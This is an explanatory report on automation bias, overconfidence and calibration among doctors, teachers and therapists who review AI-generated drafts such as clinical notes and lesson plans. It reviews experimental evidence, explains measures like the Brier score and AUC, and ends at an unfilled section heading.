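# Automation bias and overconfidence among clinicians, teachers and therapists who use AI drafting tools

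## AI drafting tools and automation bias: the background

An AI drafting tool is software that generates a document for a professional to check, edit and use. Doctors, teachers and therapists use these tools to write visit notes, replies to patients, lesson plans and treatment plans. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, but it can arise wherever a person has to approve a computer's output.

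In an invented but ordinary case, a patient with high blood pressure visits her family doctor, who uses an AI scribe, a drafting tool that records the consultation and writes the clinical note. The patient says she stopped taking one of her tablets two weeks ago because it made her dizzy. On her way out, she mentions that her brother has bowel cancer. The draft is ready a minute later and reads much like the doctor's own tidy notes, but it lists the tablet as a current medicine and leaves out her brother's cancer. With the next patient waiting, the doctor skims the draft, corrects a spelling and signs, satisfied that the note is good.

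### The tools and how people use them

All drafting tools involve roughly the same steps. The professional supplies an input, such as a recording, a patient's message or a typed request for a lesson on fractions. The tool generates a draft, which the professional reviews, edits, and then signs or uses. The input can be incomplete if a microphone misses a remark or a teacher forgets to mention that half the class reads poorly. The draft may also contain a hallucination, which is content the AI made up, or have missing content, which is information it should include but doesn't. The professional has the chance to correct these problems during review and editing.

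The last step differs between the professions. When doctors and therapists sign a note, it enters a record that other people will act on. Teachers don't sign their lesson plans, and often nobody else looks at a plan before the teacher uses it in class.

In medicine, the main AI drafting tools are AI scribes, tools that draft replies to patients' messages, and tools that write discharge instructions, care plans and letters. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. The share using it to draft replies to patients rose from 9% to 19%. The survey's headline figure of 81% is much less useful here because it covers every use of AI, including translation and literature summaries,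 and counts the 9% of physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

Use of AI in general has probably grown since then. In a November survey from Doximity, a company that offers AI tools to doctors, more than half of physicians said they use AI daily, for drafting or other tasks (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

Clinicians do some of this drafting with tools their hospital did not choose. Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed staff and students at a medical centre in Tucson, Arizona, about tools such as ChatGPT that the institution neither provides nor governs. More than 60% of respondents used AI to write emails or messages, and a similar share used it for letters, memos or reports. Only 44 of about 2,000 people responded, so the percentages are weak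 evidence, but the survey gives an idea of the range of documents that clinicians now start from an AI draft.

Teachers can use a general chatbot or a dedicated product such as MagicSchool AI to produce lesson plans, worksheets, quizzes and comments on pupils' work. Therapists use drafting tools to write progress notes (the record of each session), treatment plans and exercises for clients to do at home.

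### Automation bias and complacency

By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating routes, navigating and diagnosing malfunctions. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier (not the Mosier of the Arizona survey) wanted to know how this affected the people supervising them. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make errors by relying on the automation. They described the computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively seeking out and weighing information, meaning that the pilot uses the computer's output as a shortcut and stops looking at the other instruments.

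Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting or acting on automated output that is wrong, and an omission error is failing to notice or do something because the automated system did not flag it. The doctor in the example made a commission error over the tablet and an omission error over the brother. Missing content is a fault in the draft, whereas an omission error is a failure by the user. If the doctor had remembered the brother and added him, the draft would still have had missing content, but the doctor would not have made an omission error.

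Mosier and her colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This gives some reason to doubt arrangements that rely mainly on a required signature as a safeguard.

Pilots in a complex simulator are hard to compare with pilots who have no automation. Linda Skitka, one of Mosier's co-authors, compared students working with and without it. Her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates worked at a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended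 a response. Of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to announce six and was wrong on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did.

On the six events where the aid was silent, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the means imply 59%.) On the six events where the aid was wrong, students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

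The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The reported means suggest that they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If the aid had failed on a fifth of events and the students had behaved the same way, the gain and the loss would have cancelled out. People do adjust somewhat, though. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's readiness to stop checking, cites a study in which participants caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working by hand. Whether a tool that induces automation bias does harm therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors get past the user, and how well the user would have done alone.

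Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person, showing the word "Verify" on each of the aid's directives, and training students that they must verify the directives all made no difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. These were students at an artificial task, so the numbers will not carry over to a clinic, but the pattern is plausible because it is easier to doubt a message on the screen than to look for one that never appeared.

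Complacency is a related idea with a separate history. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as occurring when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. Complacency therefore concerns how closely someone watches a system, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight they give its output. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley had already grouped such problems under "misuse", meaning overreliance on automation, as opposed to "disuse", its neglect.

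Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that attention explains both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which goes to the task that seems to need it. This would help to explain why researchers find complacency in experts as well as novices, since experts can't use what they know when their attention is elsewhere.

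The attention account fits our doctor with the waiting patient rather well, but evidence from medicine supports it less clearly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with computerised prescribing advice that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was wrong, neither interrupting the participants nor making the cases more complex significantly changed the number of omission or commission errors. This does not refute the attention account, because an interruption is not the same as a second task that runs the whole time. But it suggests that we should not assume busier clinicians make more of these errors.

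### How checking a draft differs from following an alarm

Most of this research concerns alarms, directives and diagnostic suggestions, which present one claim at a time. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, recounts a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. The failure was serious, but clinicians had a well-defined way to check the diagnosis, because they could look at the tracing to see whether it showed atrial fibrillation.

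A clinical note may contain dozens of statements. Suppose it has 40, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole note is free of error is then 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%, so even a tool that is very accurate on each statement would produce a faulty note more often than not. Many of the faults would be trivial, which makes the serious ones harder to spot. Notes are also harder to check than the readings in Skitka's study, where students had accurate gauges in front of them throughout. A doctor has to check the note against a conversation that is over. Some tools keep a transcript, but reading it through would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

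Drafting tasks also have no single correct answer. Two competent doctors will write different notes about the same visit, and two good teachers will plan different lessons on fractions. A draft can be acceptable and contain nothing false, yet still be worse than what the professional would have written alone. Researchers therefore often measure quality by blinded rating, in which people judge the work without knowing who or what produced it.

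Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A doctor may spot a wrong dose while reading the draft, but to notice that the brother's cancer is missing, the doctor has to recall the visit independently, and a well-organised draft gives little reason to try. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent and coherent recommendation reduces the effort people put into forming an alternative, and so makes uncritical acceptance more likely. This is a proposed mechanism, not a measured effect, but it applies at least as well to a finished note as to a recommendation.

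Drafts have some advantages in this comparison. The doctor heard what the patient said, and a radiologist has no similar first-hand knowledge to check a scan against. A draft may also include details that the doctor would have forgotten by the evening.

### Trust, reliance, confidence and satisfaction

Studies of drafting tools report several kinds of opinion and behaviour that are easily confused. Trust is, roughly, the belief that the tool's output will be right. Reliance is what the user does with that output, for example signing a draft after a quick look. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats misuse and disuse as outcomes of trust, and adds that people with a heavy workload often knowingly rely on automation they consider imperfect.

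People can underestimate an automated aid's reliability and still follow it when it is wrong. The students in Skitka's study thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong directives. A survey in which doctors express doubts about AI scribes is therefore weak evidence of how carefully those doctors read their notes.

Confidence here means believing that one's own finished work, such as a signed note, is correct and complete. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) mention a trainee doctor whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. They also cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors while their confidence stayed the same. There is a hint of something similar in Skitka's data. Among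 the students with the aid, those who believed more strongly that it made their responses more accurate tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). However, there were only 39 students, and the correlations can't separate cause from effect.

Satisfaction is another separate measure. A doctor may like a scribe because it lets her look at the patient or get home on time, and these are real benefits even if the note is inaccurate. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial of two scribes in which some measures of burnout improved while both tools continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. In the AMA survey, 76% of the physicians said that AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, but this is an opinion about the technology, and nobody had checked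 it against the care that the patients received.

When professionals become more confident in their work after adopting a drafting tool, the value of review depends on whether the work has improved as much. People were overconfident long before they had these tools. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their own performance. Finding that AI users are overconfident would therefore not by itself count against AI, and the change in their confidence has to be compared with the change in the quality of their work.

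Suppose a doctor believes 80% of her notes are sound before she adopts an AI scribe, and independent reviewers find that 75% are. A year later she believes 92% are sound, and the reviewers find that 80% are. Her confidence has risen by 12 points and the quality of her notes by five, a confidence-quality gap of seven points. Her notes have improved, so she should keep the scribe. But one signed note in five is still unsound, and because she now thinks it is about one in twelve, she sees less reason than before to read the next draft closely.

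## How to test whether confidence tracks quality

To measure the gap between confidence and quality in real work, researchers have to ask professionals how confident they are in each finished document and have other people rate those documents blind. They have to do the same with a comparable group who work without the tool.

### What a fair test needs

If researchers ask a doctor how confident she is in her notes overall, they learn only an average. They can't tell whether she knows which notes are weak, which she needs to know to decide what to recheck. So they should ask about each note, after she has edited it and before she hears what anyone else thinks. It helps to ask for a probability, such as the chance that an independent reviewer would find the note accurate and complete. If she answers 80% for some notes, researchers can compare that figure with the share of those notes that pass,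 which they couldn't do if she had answered "fairly confident".

Raters should not know who or what wrote a document, because people who like or distrust AI may mark it accordingly. This is hard to guarantee. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, gave clinicians pairs of notes labelled only "Model 1" and "Model 2", but the AI's notes were wordier than the doctors' notes, so some raters may have guessed. Raters also need to know what happened at the visit, because they could not tell from the note alone if it left out that a patient had stopped taking one of her tablets. They should rate the note that the doctor signed, since she may have corrected a poor draft.

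The comparison group matters because professionals overrated their work before they had these tools. Ideally, researchers assign people to the tool at random, or have each person do some tasks with it and some without. If they compare people who chose to use the tool with everyone else, any difference may come from the kind of person who chose it rather than from the tool.

### Why surveys, self-ratings and edit rates are not enough

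Asking users whether they like a tool is faster and cheaper than these tests, but people can like a tool for the features that make it less useful. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may rate AI tutors highly for immediate answers and smooth conversation, which spare them the effort that produces learning. The argument rests largely on older psychology experiments, but it is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of quality. Doctors' impressions of how much time they save can also differ from the savings recorded in computer logs.

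Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 584 empirical papers for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. The 21 papers about recent AI tools relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

Researchers can't test whether confidence tracks quality if they rely on users' ratings of their own drafts to measure quality. A doctor who overlooks an error in her note won't mark the note down for it, so her rating measures her confidence. If researchers also treat that rating as the measure of quality, the two will agree however bad the note is.

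The edit rate is hard to interpret, though it looks more objective because software can count the words a user changes. A doctor may leave a draft alone because it is good or because she hasn't read it properly. The number of words changed is also a poor guide to how much the changes matter. Deleting the "no" from "no chest pain" in a 300-word note changes a third of one percent of the words, but it could change the patient's treatment. She may also rewrite half the note in her own style without improving it.

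In a Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed patient actors by text, then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors did the same task without AI. More experienced doctors then reviewed and edited the documents without knowing who or what had written them. On average, they thought that 40% of the sections needed edits likely to matter clinically. But when independent doctors rated the AI's cases before and after editing, the edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93% of cases and reduced it in 22%.

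The edits may have been more useful than this suggests. The reviewers were good at correcting invented details, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that reviewers and raters may have had different purposes in mind for the notes, such as billing or communicating with patients. Still, a hospital could not have determined from a high edit rate whether the notes had improved, only that its doctors were actively revising the drafts.

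### The formulas and a worked example

Let *c* be the confidence, from 0 to 1, that a professional gives to one document. Let *y* be 1 if the blind raters judge the document good and 0 if they don't. For *n* documents:

Overconfidence = average of *c* − average of *y*

Brier score = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*c* − *y*)²

The average of *y* is simply the share of documents that are good. If the first difference is negative, the professional is underconfident.

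Calibration is a stricter test than average overconfidence. Koch (2026) explains in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that when perfectly calibrated people report 70% confidence, they are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a therapist is 100% confident in half of her notes and 20% confident in the rest, and 60% of the notes in each half are good. Her average confidence is 60%, so her average overconfidence is zero, but her calibration is very poor.

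The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, is the average squared error of a set of probability judgements. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates good work from bad. Researchers often measure it with the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a professional was more confident in a randomly chosen good document than in a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Someone can be very overconfident and still discriminate well, for example by giving 99% to every good document and 90% to every bad one.

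The confidence-quality gap compares two changes:

Gap = (confidence with the tool − confidence without it) − (quality with the tool − quality without it)

If confidence and quality are both percentages, this is the same as overconfidence with the tool minus overconfidence without it.

In a hypothetical trial, teachers write lesson plans and blinded raters judge each plan good or not good. To keep the arithmetic simple, every teacher in a group has the same confidence in every plan.

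| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 85% | +20 points |
| Plans that are good | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| Overconfidence | 5 points | 17 points | +12 points |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.2465 | +0.0040 |

The plans have improved. Out of every 100, 32 are now weak, down from 40, and the pupils are probably better off. But the teachers expect only 15 to be weak, down from 35. The expected number of weak plans fell by 20 and the actual number by 8, so the confidence-quality gap is 12 points.

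The Brier score hardly changes even though overconfidence more than triples. When confidence is constant at *c* and a share *q* of the work is good, the score equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². The first term falls from 0.24 to 0.2176 because outcomes are easier to predict when more of the plans are good. The second term, the penalty for overconfidence, rises from 0.0025 to 0.0289, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Researchers who report only the Brier score could therefore miss a large rise in overconfidence.

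Because these teachers are equally confident in every plan, their AUC is 0.5. Suppose instead that the teachers with the tool are 95% confident in 60 of their plans, of which 48 are good, and 70% confident in the other 40, of which 20 are good. Average confidence is still 85% and 68 plans are still good, so overconfidence is still 17 points. But the AUC is now about 0.67 and the Brier score falls to 0.2255. Because their confidence now varies, the teachers can use it to choose which plans to recheck, even though they are still overconfident. If they recheck the 40 plans they are less sure about, they could find 20 of the 32 weak ones, whereas 40 plans chosen at random would contain about 13.

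A real trial of this kind would have to be large. With 100 plans in each group, a rise from 60% to 68% could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 560 plans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of that size by the usual statistical standard, and more if each teacher wrote several plans.

### How raters judge notes and lesson plans

These calculations are only as reliable as the quality ratings they use. For clinical notes, many researchers use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent, for a total between 9 and 45. A "synthesised" note reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and what to do about it. A fair test needs an independent rater, but in *Using ChatGPT-4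 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a member of the study team scored the notes for 14 cases.

Even careful raters can give high scores to notes with serious gaps. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared 49 notes that clinicians had written without scribes with transcripts of the visits. The notes averaged 4.0 for accuracy, 3.7 for thoroughness and more than 4 on the five other qualities scored. Yet they left out most of the issues that patients had raised, and nearly half contained information that the reviewers couldn't find in the transcript. The reviewers had the transcripts, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the high scores. The accuracy score is an overall impression, and the form has no place to count errors or record how dangerous they are.

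Averaging the scores also hides differences in accuracy. Palm and colleagues, several of whom had ties to the scribe company Suki, compared its AI-generated notes with notes that specialists wrote from the same recordings of 97 visits. They used a modified PDQI-9 with ten scored qualities and a separate yes-or-no question about hallucinations. The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 and the AI's unedited drafts 4.20, but raters found hallucinations in 31% of their reviews of the AI's notes, against 20% for the specialists' notes. The AI scored 0.15 lower for accuracy, which lowered its average across the ten qualities by only 0.015. It regained most of the lost points by being more thorough.

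Although the raters scored the specialist's notes higher, they preferred the AI's note overall in 47% of comparisons and the specialist's in 39%. So even blinded experts can reach different verdicts depending on whether researchers ask them to score a note's qualities or pick the note they like better. Researchers should decide which measure to rely on before they see the results.

The PDQI-9 also may not work as well when the author of a note changes. Vedadi and colleagues cite a study in which agreement between raters fell sharply when emergency doctors used human scribes, and they suspect that AI drafts cause a similar problem. For instance, doctors often take brevity as a sign of a good note, but it may be a poor guide to the quality of a draft that took no effort to write.

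They adapted QNOTE for their own study. Raters use this instrument to score each section of a note separately, which makes the weak section easier to find. But as *Electronic Health Records as an Educational Tool* points out, a note can have every section filled in and still lack the reasoning behind the diagnosis and plan.

The PDSQI-9 is a version of the PDQI-9 for AI-generated summaries of several earlier notes. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), the developers dropped "up to date" and "consistent" as separate items and added items for stigmatising language and citations to the original notes. They also wrote the definitions to account for hallucinations and missing content. Seven physicians trained on example cases before rating the summaries, and their scores agreed well, with a reliability of 0.87 out of 1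 for the average of several raters. A single rater would be less reliable.

The developers also showed that the PDSQI-9 separates good summaries from bad ones, but this was an easy test because they produced the bad summaries by telling weaker models to make mistakes. Two competent drafts with different faults would be harder to tell apart. Because raters compare the summary with earlier notes, they will pass an error that was already in those notes. Clinicians would need to check that the PDSQI-9 works for a scribe's note before using it for one. Therapists have even less reason to assume that it suits their records, because the developers set out to exclude psychiatry notes.

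The median rating took about ten minutes. At that speed, two raters who each scored all 1,120 documents in a trial of the size described above would need roughly 370 hours in total.

For lesson materials, raters usually work from a rubric, a grid that describes weak, adequate and strong work on each criterion. Typical criteria include whether the content is correct, whether the activities suit the pupils' age and build towards the lesson's goal, and whether the teacher will find out what the pupils have understood. Raters can score plans blind and fairly quickly, but they don't know the class, so they may give full marks to a plan that is useless because the pupils can't read the worksheet. They may also score a plan with a tidy heading for every criterion above one that an experienced teacher has only partly written down because she knows the rest.

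A worksheet can score well on a rubric, as it can on a satisfaction survey, without teaching pupils much. Raters may find a worksheet clear because it has a hint beside every problem, but those hints may leave pupils with little thinking to do. Researchers have to test the pupils to find out whether they learned anything from it.

### What happened with ChatGPT on a law-school test

In a review, Koch treats one pair of experiments as the most direct evidence on AI and self-assessment, and writes that AI improved people's performance "but the self-assessment gap widens". The original paper provides stronger evidence that performance improved than that the gap widened.

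In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 online participants to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside each problem. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. They rated their confidence on a slider after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved.

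Participants using AI solved 12.98 problems on average and thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same problems. Fernandes and colleagues summarise this as a gain of three points and an overestimate of four, though both are about 3.5 when calculated from the reported means.

Most participants described copying the problems into ChatGPT and accepting its answers. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it, so their checking did not improve the average score. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores somewhat more (a correlation of about 0.2).

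The second experiment is more informative because it had its own group without AI. The researchers also promised a small bonus for accurate self-estimates, in case people in the first experiment hadn't bothered to think about theirs.

| | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 |
| Own estimate | 13.62 | 17.13 |
| Overestimate | 3.91 | 3.82 |
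| AUC | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People overestimated their scores by almost four problems both with and without AI. With AI, their estimates rose by 3.51 problems and their scores by 3.60, so the size of the overestimate barely changed. Neither group was much good at telling which of its answers were wrong, and discrimination, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, barely changed either. With AI, average confidence was 86 out of 100 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, compared with 78 and 73 without it.

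In the first experiment, a statistical model showed more overestimation with AI than in the earlier study. But the earlier participants had answered a slightly different question and had no bonus, so the second experiment's own comparison group is the better guide. In that experiment, though, the researchers removed 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too fast, which may have made the two groups less alike.

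People who do badly on a test usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the researchers' model, this effect appeared without AI but not with it. AI users all overestimated themselves in much the same way, so a manager could not assume that only the weakest users needed checking.

We should be careful about applying any of this to drafting, because a multiple-choice problem has one right answer, the participants were not professionals doing their own jobs, and the model dates from 2024. Other experiments have gone differently. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes one in which people with access to AI were right 9% of the time, compared with 27% without it. Their willingness to admit that they didn't know was 3%, compared with 44%. Some would have answered correctly on their own but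 got the answer wrong after asking the AI. How AI affects confidence relative to quality probably depends a good deal on how often the AI is right. Both experiments would have been hard to interpret without a comparison group.

### Overconfidence in notes written without AI

Google's study also includes confidence ratings from clinicians, whose task was much closer to their usual work. The 20 early-career doctors, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants who worked without AI wrote a full note after each text consultation with a patient actor. They then rated their confidence in the note from 1 to 5, with separate questions for the patient's history and findings, the diagnosis and the plan. For the diagnosis, a 5 meant they were very confident their list of possible diagnoses was complete and accurate. Independent doctors rated the completeness of each section.

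The early-career doctors were clearly overconfident. Their discrimination was also poor, meaning that their confidence in their diagnoses and plans did not predict the independent ratings. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants were less confident on average, and their confidence matched the ratings better.

This does not mean that nurses in general judge their own work more accurately than doctors do. The nurse practitioners had a median of eight years' experience and the physician assistants six, compared with 4.5 for the doctors. All of them had to take a history by text without giving a diagnosis or advice during the conversation, which is an unnatural way for a doctor to work. Vedadi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about how the professions perform in real clinics. The confidence and completeness scales also measure slightly different things, so we can't use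 the results to calculate how overconfident each group was.

None of these clinicians had an AI draft, so a drafting tool can't have caused their overconfidence. But we can't tell from the study whether a tool would have made it worse, because nobody recorded their confidence in notes they had written with AI.

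## How professionals come to trust a generated draft

A doctor with a new AI scribe has to decide how closely to read its drafts before she knows how reliable they are. At first she can only go by how well a note reads, how sure it sounds and what she thinks of AI in general. After a month she can also go by the drafts she has already read. Several of these cues have little to do with whether the next draft is right.

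Much of the evidence on them comes from other kinds of work, such as diagnosing skin conditions from photographs and editing scientific abstracts. None of the experiments here gave teachers or therapists a draft from their own jobs. (Therapists' stated reasons for trusting AI and teachers' changing beliefs about it come later, with the evidence on their work.)

### Fluency and professional form

A language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whom this misleads in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They showed people photographs of skin conditions with an AI's diagnosis. Some participants saw nothing more, while others also saw a heat map of the photograph, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

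In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the moles and wrong about two.

| Change in laypeople's accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Diagnosis and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

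In both columns, written explanations had a larger effect than heat maps or similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph from hundreds of possible diseases. Wrong diagnoses from the AI barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests this is because experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Consistent with this, 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

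The physicians' resistance is less impressive than it looks, though, because without AI, the first condition they named was right only 11.5% of the time. Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy, so they could have followed many of the AI's mistakes without any effect on their scores. The comparison with students is more informative because both groups had the same task, but it is a correlation, since researchers can't assign people different levels of experience.

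The findings on the physicians' confidence are more encouraging. With written explanations, their accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points and their confidence by only about 3.5. Their confidence also correlated more closely with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A persuasive explanation can evidently help experts judge their own answers, even if it misleads other people.

There is also some evidence that explanations help dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone, although 20 of them did worse with explanations. In a related experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their diagnoses.

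Expertise probably protects doctors less when they review a note, because a doctor can use her training to spot an implausible dose but not to check whether the patient said she had stopped taking a tablet.

Drafting tools also show their output before the user has written anything, and this order can affect how much users defer to it. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The order made no difference to their final accuracy overall. A doctor reading a scribe's draft has heard the patient first, but she hasn't settled on her own account of the visit, so she has none to compare with the draft.

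### How sure the tool sounds

When a colleague says "I think she's still taking the medication", a doctor knows to check. Language models can also generate statements of confidence, but these have been a poor guide to which answers need checking.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested 12 models on 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, with each question worded three ways. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the possible answers. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they answered correctly and 74.4% when they answered incorrectly.

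Not all the models were overconfident. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 63%, and Qwen2-72B's average confidence of 57.7% almost matched its accuracy of 57.8%. But even these models' confidence scores discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers. Qwen2-72B was only two percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and the largest difference for any model was about six points. A doctor who used the confidence scores to choose which answers to recheck would have done little better than by choosing at random.

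The experiment tested old models on exam questions, and current models may well do better. It had no human users, so it can't show how much a confident tone increases trust. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have made its explanations sound more confident, so tone may partly explain their results.

Tone is an even weaker guide to reliability in a clinical note, because doctors conventionally write notes in flat statements. "Takes one tablet daily" reads the same whether the AI scribe transcribed it from clear audio or filled it in from unclear audio.

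### Knowing that AI wrote the draft

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) found no sign in physicians' ratings that knowing a text came from AI made them more careful or more impressed. Physicians first put 25 real clinical dilemmas to three AI systems and rated the answers out of five. They later rated answers without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them. The median scores were about the same.

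That is only modest evidence that the label doesn't matter, because the physicians had used the AI themselves only in the first stage, and the second stage included answers by people. More worryingly, the physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature that the answers cited. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were clinically correct.

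In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested how knowing the source of a draft affects the way people edit it. They recruited 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to prepare the abstracts of published papers for an imaginary conference. Each participant edited three abstracts, which were either the originals or new ones by GPT-4o. Half the participants knew which kind they had. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the original, without knowing its source, and accepted or rejected it by majority vote. Participants could earn a bonus if the reviewers accepted their work.

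Telling people that AI had written an abstract did not make them edit it more. They changed an average of 210 characters when they knew and 245 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who said they would use AI for such writing edited less when they knew the source. Reviewers nevertheless accepted 77% of the AI abstracts whose editors knew the source, compared with 71% of the others. This difference could also be due to chance, but lighter editing doesn't necessarily produce worse abstracts.

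### Editing the draft

Editing a draft could itself lead professionals to trust it. A doctor who corrects a spelling mistake and signs the note may feel that she has reviewed it. Hazra and colleagues' experiment is relevant because participants estimated how likely reviewers were to accept each abstract, both as received and with the participants' own edits.

Participants thought their edits had improved the abstracts, by similar amounts whether a person or an AI had written them. There are three reasons why we can't tell if they were right:

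- Participants gave both estimates after they had finished editing, when they had every reason to look less kindly on the version they had just changed.
- Reviewers never saw the unedited AI drafts, so nobody measured how much the editing helped.
- Participants earned more for stating higher confidence if the reviewers accepted the abstract, and lost nothing if they didn't, so it paid to exaggerate.

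Comparisons between the groups are safer, because everyone had the same reason to exaggerate. Among participants who didn't know the source, those who started from an AI abstract were slightly more confident in their finished version, by just over two points on the slider. Reviewers accepted 71% of these abstracts and 73% of those that began as human writing, which is no real difference, so the AI drafts raised confidence without improving the work. But experts had already published the human-written abstracts, so the experiment doesn't show how AI drafts compare with what the participants would have written themselves.

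Part of the extra confidence may have come from readability. Participants rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and people who found an abstract more readable tended to be more confident in their edits (r = 0.48). In one analysis, readability accounted for nearly half of the AI abstracts' effect on confidence, but in another, which adjusted for gender and education as well as readability, the effect hardly shrank.

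Participants with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones, while less qualified participants edited the human ones more heavily. This fits Xu and colleagues' study, where people with more training were harder to impress.

### Effort and attitudes to AI

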